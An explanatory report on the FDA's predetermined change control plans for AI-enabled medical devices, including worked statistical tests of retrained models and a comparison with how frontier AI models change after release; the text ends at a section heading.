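# FDA Predetermined Change Control Plans and the Approval of Frontier AI Models That Keep Changing

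## Why is it hard to approve a product that keeps changing?

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) describes the changes a company expects to make to a medical device later, and how it will test each one before release. The company submits the plan to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorizes the plan together with the device, the company can make those changes without applying again. The FDA developed PCCPs for software that learns from data, because companies want to retrain such software after it goes on sale.

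Frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable at a given time, also change after release. Some scientists and legislators want a regulator to approve these models before the public can use them, much as the FDA approves drugs and devices. The regulator would have to decide what its approval still covers after the developer changes the model. Device regulators have faced this problem for decades with simpler products.

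### What an approval covers

An approval is a judgement about one version of a product. The maker tests that version, and the regulator decides from the results whether it can be sold. When the maker then changes the product, the results describe a version that is no longer on sale. Often this matters little. The FDA considers a new label colour so trivial that it does not want the change mentioned even in the maker's annual report. But a new sensor or dose calculation is a more serious change, so the regulator needs a rule for deciding which later versions the old evidence still supports.

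If the rule for which changes need review is too strict, reviewers spend their time on minor repairs, and makers put off useful fixes to avoid the paperwork. If it is too loose, a series of small changes can leave a product very different from any version that was tested. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the FDA clears a program that finds 90% of the tumours in a set of scans. The maker retrains it five times, and each retraining lowers that figure by one percentage point. If the maker compares each version only with the one before, no single drop looks serious, yet the fifth version finds only 85%. In an early memo on device changes, the FDA addressed this problem by telling makers to compare every changed device with the one it had most recently cleared, so that many small changes together can require a new filing even if none would alone.

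### Three routes to market, and when a maker must file again

The FDA sorts devices by risk into classes I, II and III, with class III the riskiest. A class III device generally needs premarket approval (PMA), which requires the maker to supply its own evidence that the device is safe and effective.

Most makers of lower-risk devices that need review use a lighter route, the 510(k) notification, named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker argues that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate device, one already lawfully on the market. According to MedDeviceGuide's copy of the regulations, *21 CFR 807 Subpart E* (2026), a predicate can be a device sold before May 28, 1976, one that the FDA has moved down from class III, or one that itself came through the 510(k) route. The last option allows chains in which each device resembles the one before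 it, but the newest may only loosely resemble the oldest.

The FDA's De Novo route is for devices that carry modest risk but have no predicate because they are the first of their kind. The FDA places such a device in class I or II if the rules that apply to all devices, with or without extra requirements written for that type of device, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), its guidance on these plans for AI devices, uses "marketing submission" for an application by any of the three routes.

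Two provisions of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR) govern what happens when the maker changes the device afterwards:

- Under 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), the maker of a 510(k) device must file a new notification for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". The same holds for a major change in intended use, which is the purpose for which the maker offers the product.
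- Under 21 CFR 814.39(a), the holder of a PMA must file a supplement, and normally wait for approval, before making any change that affects safety or effectiveness.

The PMA trigger is broader because it omits the word "significantly." Both provisions cover improvements as well as changes for the worse, so the FDA may want to see proof that a changed detector is better.

The maker applies the test first. It assesses the risk of a change, and if it concludes that the change falls below the threshold, it records its reasoning in its own quality system and proceeds without a new filing. FDA's *Is a new 510(k) required for a modification to the device?* gives examples of changes that may require a new filing, such as adding a new group of patients, moving a product from hospital to home use, or declaring it compatible with an accessory that the original clearance did not cover. For software,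 the examples include changes that introduce a risk of significant harm, alter the controls that prevent such harm, or significantly affect clinical performance. A software change is a design change even if engineers call it a "hot patch" or a "tweak".

The two routes also differ in what the maker has to send. A 510(k) has no supplements, so a change above the threshold requires a new notification, although a shorter form exists for changes that do not affect the intended use or the basic technology. FDA's *PMA Supplements and Amendments* lays out a graded set of filings for PMA devices. A new medical use that needs substantial clinical data can go to an outside panel of experts. A significant change to software goes into a 180-day supplement. Certain labelling and manufacturing changes that make a device safer may take effect before the FDA has approved them. A design change large enough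 to amount to a new generation of the device may call for a complete new PMA.

### Why retrained software did not fit

These rules suit a product whose maker changes it occasionally, for a reason, and can say exactly what changed. They suit machine learning software badly. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set by training on data. Retraining on newer data produces new weights and is meant to change how well the software performs. Because the filing triggers concern performance, a successful retraining could easily require a new submission.

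If a maker wanted to retrain a 510(k) device every three months and found each time that the change was above the threshold, regulation would require it to notify the FDA at least 90 days before distributing each new version. Four 90-day notices a year take up 360 days, so the maker would almost always have one pending while it prepared the next version. For a PMA device, two 180-day supplements would also take up 360 days.

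Software that keeps learning in use is even harder to approve, since it has no fixed version for the maker to test and describe. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2019) pointed out that the FDA had until then cleared or approved only "locked" algorithms, which the maker trains and then checks again at every update. A locked program is easier to regulate but gives up much of the appeal of machine learning. FDA guidance counts the ability to improve with real-world data among the technology's greatest potential benefits. Makers could leave their software unchanged and let it become outdated, or improve it and keep filing with the FDA.

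To address this problem, the FDA proposed in an April 2019 discussion paper to review the maker's planned changes ("pre-specifications") and its method for controlling them (an "algorithm change protocol"), as Mulero (2019) reported in *FDA Proposes Regulatory Framework for AI- and Machine Learning-Driven SaMD*. The agency acknowledged that this "may require additional statutory authority", a passage highlighted by the law firm Covington (2019). Congress granted that authority on December 29, 2022, by adding section 515C to the Act. The FDA published draft guidance in April 2023, added the exception to its filing rules in March 2024 through *Medical Devices; Technical Amendments* (2024), and issued final guidance on December 4, 2024. It reissued that guidance in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

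In the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, Section 515C also says that a later device may use as its predicate only the version that the FDA cleared or approved, before any change under the plan. Without that limit, a competitor could claim equivalence to a version that the FDA had never examined, and later devices could then claim equivalence to the competitor's.

### What changes in a frontier model after release

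A medical device usually has one job, while a frontier model writes, codes, translates, advises and increasingly acts on a user's behalf. Its developer can also change it in ways other than retraining. Suppose a company releases a general-purpose assistant in January. Over the next year, the company might do all of the following.

In March the company fine-tunes the existing model, training it further on worked accounting problems so that it makes fewer mistakes with tax questions. This changes the weights. In April the company edits the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation, and deletes a line telling it to send legal questions to a lawyer. The weights stay the same, but users with legal questions now get a different product. In June the company connects the assistant to new tools that let it read a user's email and send replies. Prompts and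 tools are both part of the scaffolding, the software around a model that changes what it can do without changing its weights.

The company may also alter its safeguards, the measures that reduce harm from the model. In August it loosens a filter that blocked harmless chemistry homework, and some chemistry requests that are not homework now get through too. In September it changes the access terms so that every paying customer can use a version previously restricted to vetted security firms. In December it replaces the model with a new one trained from scratch but keeps the product name. A customer who has used the assistant all year may have noticed only the email feature.

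Most of these have a rough counterpart in the FDA's lists, so the device rules seem at least a sensible place to look for ideas. Loosening the chemistry filter resembles a change to the controls that prevent significant harm. Opening a restricted version to the public is a little like moving a device from prescription to over-the-counter sale. The email connection is like adding an accessory that the original clearance did not cover. The December replacement looks like the new generation that may need a full PMA.

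The comparison between medical devices and frontier models is weakest on intended use. A tumour detector has a stated purpose, so a maker who changes it knows roughly what to test again. Nobody can list everything people do with a general-purpose assistant, and a change that improves its accounting may alter its behaviour in areas no one thought to check. What a model can do also depends on how it is deployed. Libnanews' *AI*, an article on proposals for controls before release, notes that a useful test has to specify which version the testers examined and under what conditions, because a model that only produces text cannot do what a software agent can.

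People other than the developer also change the product. Business customers write their own system prompts and connect their own tools, and if the developer publishes the weights, anyone with the skill and the computers can fine-tune them. A device maker's plan describes only what the device maker will do, so a similar plan for an AI model would not cover these changes.

### Who approves these models now

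As of the start of December 2026, no frontier model needed FDA-style approval merely because it was a frontier model. The legal definition of a device depends on intended use, so a company could bring a model under device law by offering it for diagnosing disease. The same model sold as a general assistant does not come under device law just because it is powerful.

Pressure for stricter oversight has grown. In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, whose early work underlies much of modern AI, called for an FDA-style approval system (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). Such a system remains a proposal. The executive order on AI security that President Trump signed on June 2 set up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA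 Resources* notes that the order expressly excludes mandatory licensing, preclearance and permits.

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, would go further. It would have the National Security Agency review covered models before release, and again before deployment after "substantial modifications". Regulators implementing the bill would have to define which modifications are substantial, a problem device regulators also face. The bill is not law. After the November elections, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it was unclear what shape any congressional action on AI would take.

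An obvious objection to licensing AI models is that review would be too slow. In Sky News Arabia's *"FDA" للذكاء الاصطناعي.. هل هي فكرة قابلة للتطبيق؟*, an Arabic-language article on Hinton's proposal, the AI analyst Alan al-Qareh argues that a drug takes ten years to get from laboratory to patient while a model is out of date within six months, so companies forced to wait years for a licence would release obsolete technology. He prefers compulsory insurance and direct liability for harm. His figures are round ones, and they count against a slow review of every version much more than against a single review that also settles which later changes are allowed, which is the kind the FDA's device plans offer. It is unclear whether a regulator could authorize a frontier model's fine-tuning, scaffolding changes and frequent new versions in advance and still know what it had approved.

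## What does a predetermined change control plan contain, and how is it used?

Congress authorized these plans in section 515C (21 U.S.C. 360e-4), which is about 400 words long and leaves the details to the FDA. Most of what a plan contains therefore comes from FDA guidance, which is not binding, so a maker can take another approach if it still meets the law.

### What section 515C allows

If a change is consistent with a plan the FDA has authorized, subsection (a) waives the supplement for a PMA device, and subsection (b) waives the new notification for a 510(k) device. The waiver applies only to changes that would otherwise need a filing, so minor changes do not belong in a plan.

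Congress lets the FDA approve a plan for a PMA device only "if the device remains safe and effective without any change", and the 510(k) wording is nearly identical. The version that goes on sale must therefore be good enough on its own, even if the maker never carries out a planned update. For example, a company whose tumour detector misses too many tumours cannot get authorization by promising to retrain it next year.

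Read literally, the condition concerns only the unchanged device. For 510(k) plans, Congress added that the device must remain substantially equivalent to its predicate, but it added no matching condition for the changed version of a PMA device. The FDA closes this gap in its guidance. Before authorizing a plan, it must reach a favourable conclusion about the device "including each modification specified in the PCCP". Reviewers therefore judge later versions before anyone has built them, using the maker's description of the changes and the planned tests.

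Section 515C also lets the FDA require that a plan include any labelling users need as the device changes, a duty to notify if the device does not work as intended under the plan, and performance requirements for the changes.

Congress allowed plans for any type of device, not only AI or software. In a January 2025 webinar, transcribed as FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), an FDA official called Section 515C "self-executing", which means that device makers can propose plans without waiting for further rules. Plans are optional, and makers can keep filing for each change instead. Section 515C does not mention the De Novo route. For devices on that route, the FDA relies on the separate provision that created it, and expects to write requirements for plans into the special rules for each new type of device.

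Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* that the FDA let some makers include change control plans before Congress acted. He also reports that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, through which national regulators coordinate their rules, has finalized a document on the principles and key elements of such plans for agencies that want to adopt them.

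### Listing the changes

The FDA's December 2024 guidance divides a plan into a Description of Modifications, a Modification Protocol and an Impact Assessment. The FDA reissued the guidance on August 18, 2025, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes a reissued text that covers the same material, including plan contents, labelling, quality-system duties and a decision flowchart. The Mondaq summary of the same title lists six example scenarios, the same number as in the December 2024 version.

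One of those scenarios shows what goes into each part. The device is hypothetical software for intensive care units. It takes heart, blood pressure and blood oxygen signals from a bedside monitor, and sounds an alarm when its AI model detects patterns that appear as a patient starts to become unstable. The maker wants to retrain the model on more data so that it raises fewer false alarms. Suppose the maker also wants the software to accept signals from a second brand of blood oxygen sensor. This second change is invented for this report, but the FDA says that adding a new source of the same kind of signal may suit a plan.

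In the Description of Modifications, the maker lists each change separately, gives the reason for it and states how the device will perform afterwards. An entry such as "retrain from time to time to improve accuracy" would be too vague. The FDA wants changes that are specific enough for the maker to test, and it recommends a limited number of them so that reviewers can work efficiently. The maker also has to state:

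- whether people or software will put the change into effect. The FDA will consider plans for software that updates itself, often called continuous learning, and suggests that makers set boundaries on how far such updates can go.
- whether every customer will get the same change, or whether each hospital will get a version adapted to its own patients.
- how often the maker expects to update the device, which could be once a year or continuously.

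The FDA names three types of change that may be suitable. The first is retraining that improves measured performance on the same kind of data. The second is a change to inputs or compatible equipment, such as the new sensor. The third is a limited change in use, such as a claim about a group of patients whom the original authorization covered but for whom the maker had too little data. The FDA generally will not authorize other changes in advance, especially a new intended use.

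### Promising how to test them

The Modification Protocol is usually the longest and most technical part. For every listed change, the maker explains how it will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and release the update.

**Data management.** The maker builds the model with training data, uses separate tuning data to choose among a few trained candidates, and tests the finished model on data not used in either step. The FDA says test data should generally come from several sites other than those that supplied the training and tuning data, because a model can learn patterns specific to one hospital.

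Repeated updates can make a test set less reliable. Each time developers see a score, they learn a little about which cases the model gets wrong. After several rounds, they may be fitting the model to the test, raising its scores without improving its performance on new patients. The FDA therefore asks how the maker will keep developers away from the test data, and how it will prevent bias if it uses the same data more than once.

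The maker must also explain how it will establish the right answer for each case, which the FDA calls the reference standard. For the bedside software, a panel of doctors might review each recording and decide whether the patient was becoming unstable. The FDA would want to know how many doctors took part, what their qualifications were and how they settled disagreements. It also asks how new records will replace old ones as patients and treatments change.

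**Retraining.** The maker identifies which parts of the software may change and what will trigger retraining. This could be a set amount of new data, a fixed date or signs of drift, meaning that current patients no longer resemble those in the training data. If the maker plans to change the model's structure, for example by adding layers to a neural network, it has to justify that separately. If it will retrain only one component, it explains how it will make sure the others still work.

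**Performance evaluation.** The maker fixes its study design, measurements, statistical tests and acceptance criteria before it has any results. The FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the most recent version. The comparison with the original guards against a gradual decline like the tumour detector's. The comparison with the most recent version catches the loss of earlier gains. If the first retraining raised sensitivity from 90% to 95% and the second lowered it to 91%, the device would still beat the original but would be worse than the version hospitals already had.

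The FDA also asks about difficult cases and high-risk patient groups, and about how the maker will keep a gain on one measure from causing an unacceptable loss on another. If the acceptance criteria differ from those used for the original device, the maker has to explain why.

The **update procedures** describe how the maker will install the update, tell users about it and monitor the device afterwards. The FDA suggests asking whether a hospital can decline the update, how the maker will check that critical alarms still work after installation, and whether there is a plan for going back to the previous version. It also suggests asking whether doctors who could run old patient data through the new model will be told when the answer changes in a way that matters for treatment.

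The FDA suggests a traceability table to connect these promises to the listed changes. For the bedside software, it might look like this, with invented methods:

| Planned change | Data management | Retraining | Performance evaluation | Update procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain to reduce false alarms | Method A: new recordings from several hospitals, split into training, tuning and test sets | Method B: retrain the whole model on old and new recordings | Method C: fewer false alarms, with sensitivity within a fixed margin of the original | Method E: revised labelling, notice to hospitals, monitoring |
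| Accept a second brand of oxygen sensor | Method A | None: the weights stay the same | Method D: the same patients wear both sensors, and performance must be equivalent | Method E |

A reviewer can read across a row to see whether a change lacks a test. The two changes share methods for collecting data and releasing updates, but they need different tests because they can fail in different ways. The FDA's sample table also reuses some methods across changes.

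### Weighing the changes together

Even if each change is safe alone, the combination may not be. In the Impact Assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of the whole plan. The FDA sets it five tasks:

1. Compare the device with each change, made alone, to the device with no changes. For the bedside software, that means one comparison for the retrained model and one for the new sensor.
2. Discuss the benefits and risks of each change, including harm to patients and unintended bias. Fewer false alarms may make staff quicker to respond to real ones. But the retrained model might miss more emergencies, or do worse for a group of patients who are scarce in the new data.
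3. Explain how the tests in the Modification Protocol keep the device safe and effective in spite of those risks.
4. Discuss how one change affects another. If every new training recording came from the old brand of sensor, the retrained model might handle the new brand worse than the original model did.
5. Describe the cumulative effect of making all the changes.

The fourth and fifth tasks quickly get harder as a plan includes more changes. Two optional changes allow four possible devices, with neither change, either one, or both. Six optional changes allow 64. The FDA asks for a discussion of how the changes interact but does not demand a separate test of every combination. The rapid growth in combinations is a good reason for its advice to keep the list short.

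The assessment also has to cover the rest of the device. For instance, if retraining delayed the model's output by a few seconds, the maker would have to consider how the delay affected the alarm, even though the alarm had not changed.

### Getting the plan authorized

A company must include its plan in a marketing submission that ends in an FDA decision on the device. The FDA encourages companies to get comments on a plan in a preliminary meeting, especially for software that updates itself, but it will not authorize the plan there. A company that already sells a device without a plan can add one only by making a new submission.

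The maker of a 510(k) device cannot propose its first plan through a Special 510(k), the short form for changes to its own product. FDA Law Blog's *Small Change FDA's Final Predetermined Change Control Plan PCCP Guidance Ditches ML* (2025) notes that the FDA's electronic template blocks the attempt with an error message. An FDA official said in the webinar that the short form may not contain the information reviewers need for a first plan.

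The FDA expects to negotiate a plan's text with the company. A participant in the webinar who had taken a plan through review said the company and the reviewers exchanged edits repeatedly before agreeing on a final version. If they cannot agree, the company can withdraw the plan and the FDA can still authorize the device without it. If they agree, the FDA cites the plan's title and version number in its authorization letter. A device should have only one authorized plan at a time, so that the company and the FDA both know which promises apply.

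### Taking one change through the plan

Suppose the FDA has authorized the bedside software with its plan, and a year later the maker has collected enough recordings to retrain the model. The guidance includes a flowchart with two main questions for deciding what happens next.

The first question is whether the Description of Modifications includes this change. It does, because the maker listed retraining on the same kinds of signals to reduce false alarms. The second is whether the maker followed the Modification Protocol. The maker must have collected the data, retrained the model and run the tests as promised, and the new version must have met the acceptance criteria. If so, the maker can release the update without a new submission, and it records the change and its analysis in its quality system. The flowchart has no step at which the maker sends the results to the FDA and waits for a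 reply.

If a change is not in the plan, the ordinary rules determine whether it needs a new submission. If a change is in the plan but the maker did not follow the protocol, it will probably need a new submission, because a plan lists only changes that would normally require one.

The FDA recommends that the original labelling explain that the device uses machine learning and has an authorized plan, so that users expect updates that may alter its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the maker revises the labelling to describe the change, the data behind it, the device's current performance and how users will learn of later changes. This information matters in intensive care, where a nurse who has learned that one alarm in three is false may need to respond differently if that rate drops or a new version starts missing a certain kind of case.

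The labelling should describe only changes that have been made to the user's version. If it describes an improvement that the maker has not installed, the FDA may treat the device as misbranded. The FDA also wants the public summary of its decision to list the planned changes, the test methods and the performance each change must reach, without trade secrets.

In a variation on the FDA's example, the maker notices after retraining that the model can now predict instability before it begins, which the old version could not do. To advertise this, the maker needs a new submission, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions about the future. The false alarm rate also stays the same in this variation, although the planned change was meant to reduce it. The model would therefore seem to miss the plan's criterion even if the maker never mentioned the new ability, but the FDA does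 not discuss this.

### Working through the numbers

The FDA's acceptance criteria for the bedside software use letters in place of numbers. The retrained model must produce significantly fewer false alarms than the original. Its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it catches, may fall below the original's by no more than a set amount, called the non-inferiority margin. All the figures that follow are invented.

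Suppose the original model catches 540 of 600 emergencies, or 90%. The maker tests the retrained model on a separate sample of 600, and it catches 537, or 89.5%. The observed loss is half a percentage point and the margin is 3 points, so the retrained model appears to pass easily.

But both figures come from samples, and a different 600 emergencies would have given slightly different results. The maker needs to show that the true loss is unlikely to exceed 3 points. It does this by calculating a one-sided 95% lower bound on the difference:

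lower bound = (new − old) − 1.645 × √[new × (1 − new) / n + old × (1 − old) / n]

"New" and "old" are the two sensitivities, written as proportions, and n is the number of emergencies in each sample. The square root is the standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary from sample to sample. With a multiplier of 1.645, the bound would lie below the true difference in about 95% of repeated tests.

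With 600 emergencies in each sample, the standard error is 1.75 points. Multiplying by 1.645 gives 2.9 points, and subtracting that from −0.5 gives a lower bound of about −3.4. This is below the margin of −3, so the change fails. With 1,200 in each sample and the same two percentages, the standard error falls to 1.24 points and the bound is about −2.5, so the change passes. The model is no better, but the larger samples give the maker enough evidence to rule out a loss of 3 points.

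The maker could also have run both versions on the same 600 recordings. Suppose the original catches 15 emergencies that the new model misses, and the new model catches 12 that the original misses. The difference is still half a point, but luck in the choice of patients matters less because the patients are the same for both versions, and only the 27 recordings on which they disagree add uncertainty.

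| Test design | Observed difference | Standard error | Lower bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 emergencies per version, separate samples | −0.5 points | 1.75 points | −3.4 points | Fails |
| 1,200 emergencies per version, separate samples | −0.5 points | 1.24 points | −2.5 points | Passes |
| The same 600 emergencies for both versions | −0.5 points | 0.87 points | −1.9 points | Passes |

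The maker therefore has to design the test carefully before it submits the plan. Even with 1,200 emergencies per version, a new model that really is half a point worse will pass only about 65% of the time. With 600 per version, it will pass only about 41% of the time.

For false alarms, by contrast, the maker has to prove an improvement. Suppose it examines 2,000 hour-long recordings of stable patients for each version. The original raises a false alarm in 400 of them, or 20%, and the retrained model in 320, or 16%. The difference is −4 points, with a standard error of 1.2 points. The upper bound on the true difference is about −2.0 points, which is below zero, so the improvement counts as significant. If the retrained model had raised false alarms in 19% of recordings, the upper bound would have been about +1.1 points, and the change would have failed even though the model gave fewer false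 alarms than the original.

The model has to pass both tests. Otherwise the maker could reduce false alarms just by making the software slower to raise any alarm, and more emergencies would go unnoticed.

The size of the margin matters a lot. A 3-point loss means 30 more missed emergencies in every 1,000, and the test with 1,200 per version rules out only losses greater than about 25 per 1,000. The FDA asks makers about the clinical considerations behind their criteria. But once it accepts a margin, it does not review that margin again before each update, so a margin that is too generous will affect every retraining under the plan.

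### When a change fails, or the maker departs from the plan

The FDA wants the plan to prevent the maker in the first row of the table from simply running the test again. If a change misses its criteria and the maker cannot resolve the failure, the maker records the failure and does not release the change. It may repeat the test only if an investigation finds a cause unrelated to the plan, such as, perhaps, a fault in the test computer. A sample that was too small would probably not qualify, since the maker chose the sample size in its protocol.

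Without this rule, the maker could weaken the criteria by retesting on new samples until the model passed. A model that is truly 3 points worse has about a 5% chance of passing any single test, but about a 23% chance of passing at least one of five.

If an updated version fails a test, the maker still complies with the plan by keeping the old version on sale, but not if it releases the failed version. The FDA counts it as a deviation whenever a maker does not or cannot follow its authorized plan, regardless of intent. In another FDA scenario, a company plans to retrain software that recommends ventilator settings. The change is listed in its plan, but the company has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, so it needs a new marketing submission.

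The FDA states that deviations from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded". In device law, these terms include products sold without a required approval or notification. A maker that ignores its plan is therefore in much the same position as one that never had a plan and skipped the filing. Federal law prohibits shipping such a device between states, and the FDA can seize products or ask a court for an injunction.

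A maker does not deviate from its plan if it decides against a planned change or files a new submission instead of using the plan. If a maker thinks a deviation is too minor to matter, the FDA strongly encourages it to talk to the reviewers.

### Changing the plan itself

A maker may also need to change the plan itself. The maker of the bedside software may find that 600 emergencies per version are too few for a fair test, or it may want to add a third brand of sensor. Either would mean editing an authorized plan, and the FDA expects most edits to need a new marketing submission. If edits needed no submission, a maker could relax an acceptance criterion when a model was about to miss it.

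A maker can sometimes revise its plan through a Special 510(k), a lighter process than the first submission, provided that the changes concern its own device and established methods exist for evaluating them. FDA Law Blog reports that the electronic template recommends attaching a clean copy and a marked-up copy of the revised plan. The FDA then concentrates on what is new. It does not intend to reassess updates that the maker has already made under the old plan, but it does want a summary of them so that it knows the device's current state.

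If a company wants to make a significant change that the plan does not cover, it has to make a new submission and include the plan again, because the FDA authorizes a plan only for the device it reviewed. In the FDA webinar, an official said that the company then has to "establish or re-establish" the plan for the modified device.

### Why the quality system matters

Since the FDA does not see the test results before each release, it relies heavily on the maker's quality system, which consists of the company's written procedures for designing, making, checking and correcting its products, and the records of how it followed them. Under a plan, the maker still has to produce the information it would otherwise have sent to the FDA, but keeps it in its own files. If the retrained model later misses an emergency, those files should show which data the maker used, the test results and who approved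 the release.

A company with a poor quality system may therefore not get a plan at all. For a PMA device, the FDA must refuse to approve a plan if it finds that the maker's manufacturing methods, facilities or controls do not meet the quality-system regulation. For a 510(k) device, the FDA's power is narrower, and it may withhold clearance in particular cases if the company's record shows failures that could seriously endanger health. According to Mondaq, both grounds for refusal remain in the August 2025 version.

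The regulation, 21 CFR Part 820, changed on February 2, 2026, when a rule the FDA had issued two years earlier took effect. The rule replaced most of the regulation's requirements with those of ISO 13485:2016, the international quality standard for medical device makers. The FDA considers the two sets of requirements substantially similar as a whole, so a maker's basic duties under a plan are much the same as before. However, the December 2024 guidance tells makers to record changes in the "device master record" that the old regulation required, and it cites the old rule that records be kept for the device's expected life and at least two years from its release. The FDA said it would update these references once the new rule took effect.

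## Which changes will the FDA not authorize in advance?

The FDA has no complete list of these changes. In its December 2024 guidance, it says that a change may suit one device's plan but not another's, and that some changes may not suit any plan. It sets a few general rules and illustrates them with six invented devices, each with at least one change that needs a new submission. Some of those changes could probably have gone into the plan if the maker had thought of them earlier, but others could not.

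### New risks and new clinical data

A planned change should maintain or improve the safety or effectiveness of the device. In a September 2024 webinar on a proposed policy for devices of every type, FDA officials said a plan should not list everything the maker might do (transcript, *Draft Guidance*, 2024). If the changes affect too many parts of the device, reviewers may be unable to reach a decision.

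For 510(k) and De Novo devices, the proposed policy generally lets a maker plan for a change that alters an existing risk, even significantly, but not for one that adds a new risk. For example, a blood potassium test carries the risk that a sample will spoil before the laboratory measures it. Extending the permitted storage time from two hours to four affects that risk, so it may go into a plan. Letting patients collect samples at home generally may not, because it would add new risk. The policy is stricter for PMA devices, where only minor changes and certain manufacturing changes generally qualify. A pacemaker company could plan a small correction to the software that estimates battery life, but probably not a new kind of battery.

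The officials also named changes that generally do not belong in a 510(k) or De Novo plan:

- turning a single-use device into a reusable one
- moving from prescription to over-the-counter sale
- adding a new patient population
- fixing a safety problem or responding to a recall
- any change that may need new clinical data

The last item doesn't seem to stop makers from retraining and testing an AI model on new patient records, as they usually do. In one of the FDA's own AI examples, a maker uses additional clinical performance data and stays within its plan. The limit may depend on how much judgement the results require. An official at the September webinar said that clinical trial results often leave "a lot of grayness", which makes it hard to agree in advance on what they will mean. Testing a retrained model against fixed answers and a fixed margin leaves less room for disagreement.

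The rule also has exceptions. The FDA had already authorized a plan that let the maker of a diagnostic test add a human genetic variant, because the clinical evidence came from published literature. But in a January 2025 webinar on the FDA's AI guidance, an official said a change would probably be too significant for a plan if studying it required the agency's permission to use an experimental device.

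The September policy was a draft for public comment, and makers were not yet supposed to follow it. It is still useful because it includes reasoning that the AI guidance mostly leaves out.

### Staying within the stated use

A planned change must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA says it should normally also keep the same indications for use, which are more specific and state the disease or condition the device addresses and the patients it is for. The FDA believes it would struggle to judge most changes to these indications in advance, but it allows for a few, such as naming an additional piece of equipment that works with the device.

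Section 515C, as printed in the U.S. Code, does not mention intended use. For 510(k) devices, the limit on changing intended use follows easily from the substantial equivalence requirement, because two devices with different intended uses are not equivalent. PMA devices have no such requirement, so for them the limit depends more on the FDA's reading of the law.

In one of the FDA's examples, software highlights possible abnormalities in shoulder ultrasounds of adults and children. The maker retrains it and wants to advertise better results in a subset of the children. The indications already covered those children, but the plan did not mention this improvement, so the maker has to file a new submission. It could probably have avoided this by putting the improvement in the plan, since the FDA lists better performance in a group of existing patients among the changes a plan may include.

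In the other example, software checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes. The maker uses the same images to train it to spot a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, and the new function is as accurate as the old one. The maker still needs a new submission. Here, listing the change in advance would probably not have helped, because a collapsed lung is a different condition from a misplaced tube.

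### The monitor that learned to predict

The intensive care software from the previous section, which learned to predict instability, is a harder case. In the FDA's account, the maker files a new submission because it wants to add prediction to the indications for use. The FDA does not say that the ability alone would have prompted one.

The FDA does not discuss what happens if the maker doesn't disclose an ability that no reviewer has considered. Suppose that, unlike in the FDA's scenario, false alarms had fallen from 20% to 16%, as in the earlier worked example, and sensitivity had stayed within its margin. The plan lists retraining and the model has passed its tests, so under the FDA's flowchart the maker could release the model, including the undisclosed ability, without a new submission.

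This might be harmless if the alarm still sounded only when instability began. If it sounded 20 minutes earlier, nurses would in effect have a different product. They would go to patients who looked well, and might start treatment too soon or learn to ignore the alarm.

The plan's own tests might catch the problem by accident. In the worked example, the maker ran the retrained model on 2,000 recordings of stable patients, and it raised a false alarm in 320. If 60 other patients in that set had become unstable shortly after their recordings ended, and the model had sounded an alarm for all of them, the test would have counted 60 more false alarms because the patients were stable during the recordings. The total would have been 380, or 19%, which is not significantly better than the original model's 20%. The retrained model would have failed because it detected instability early. If the maker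 had excluded patients who deteriorated soon after their recordings, the test would not have included those early alarms, and the model would have passed.

Staying silent also conflicts with the FDA's labelling advice that makers summarize a device's current performance after an update. Describing the early alarms is a new claim, so the maker has to file. If the maker omits them, it can release the update at once, but nurses have to discover the change themselves. This gives makers a reason not to look closely at what else a retrained model can do.

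The FDA could argue that earlier alarms are a separate change that the plan didn't cover. The ordinary filing rule would then apply, and it covers changes that could significantly affect safety whether or not the maker advertises them. The maker could answer that it made only one change, the retraining, and that the FDA had authorized it. The FDA invites makers to ask its reviewers when they are unsure whether a change fits a plan, which would be sensible here.

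### A new camera, a new user and a new answer key

Another FDA example is software that helps primary care providers assess skin lesions from photographs. The maker tested it with one camera and has a plan to extend it to smartphones and tablets. Each new camera must meet minimum specifications, and the software must reach a minimum performance on it, but the plan does not need to name each phone. The maker can therefore add phones that did not exist when the FDA authorized the plan.

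The maker cannot add a thermographic camera, which records heat instead of visible light, under its plan. The FDA's reason is that the plan did not specify this technology. It is less clear whether the maker could have included it. The guidance allows "limited modifications" for new types of input, but its example is adding a patient's age, a much smaller step than teaching a model to read a new kind of image.

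The maker also wants to offer the software directly to patients, with advice to see a dermatologist if a lesion looks suspicious. Even if the model and its accuracy stayed the same, a patient who gets a reassuring result may not make an appointment, whereas a doctor could still examine the lesion and order a biopsy. The FDA says this change brings many risks that the plan does not address. A more detailed plan probably would not have helped, because the proposed policy for all devices generally excludes moves from prescription to over-the-counter use.

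The maker of the ventilator software had planned to retrain it for patients with a particular condition, for whom the company had lacked data. The company still had to file because it changed its reference standard, or answer key.

Changing the reference answers can change a program's score even when the software stays the same. Suppose an unchanged program agrees with one panel of doctors in 900 of 1,000 cases and with a second panel in 930. Its score would rise by 3 percentage points, enough to hide a real loss of the same size in a retrained version. The maker could make the comparison fair by scoring both versions against the new panel, but no reviewer would have checked whether the new panel's answers were any good.

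A maker does not have to replace its methods every time better ones appear. Someone at the September 2024 webinar asked what to do if a published testing standard is revised after the FDA has authorized a plan that relies on it. An FDA official answered that the old version would probably still be appropriate.

### Updates that install themselves or differ between hospitals

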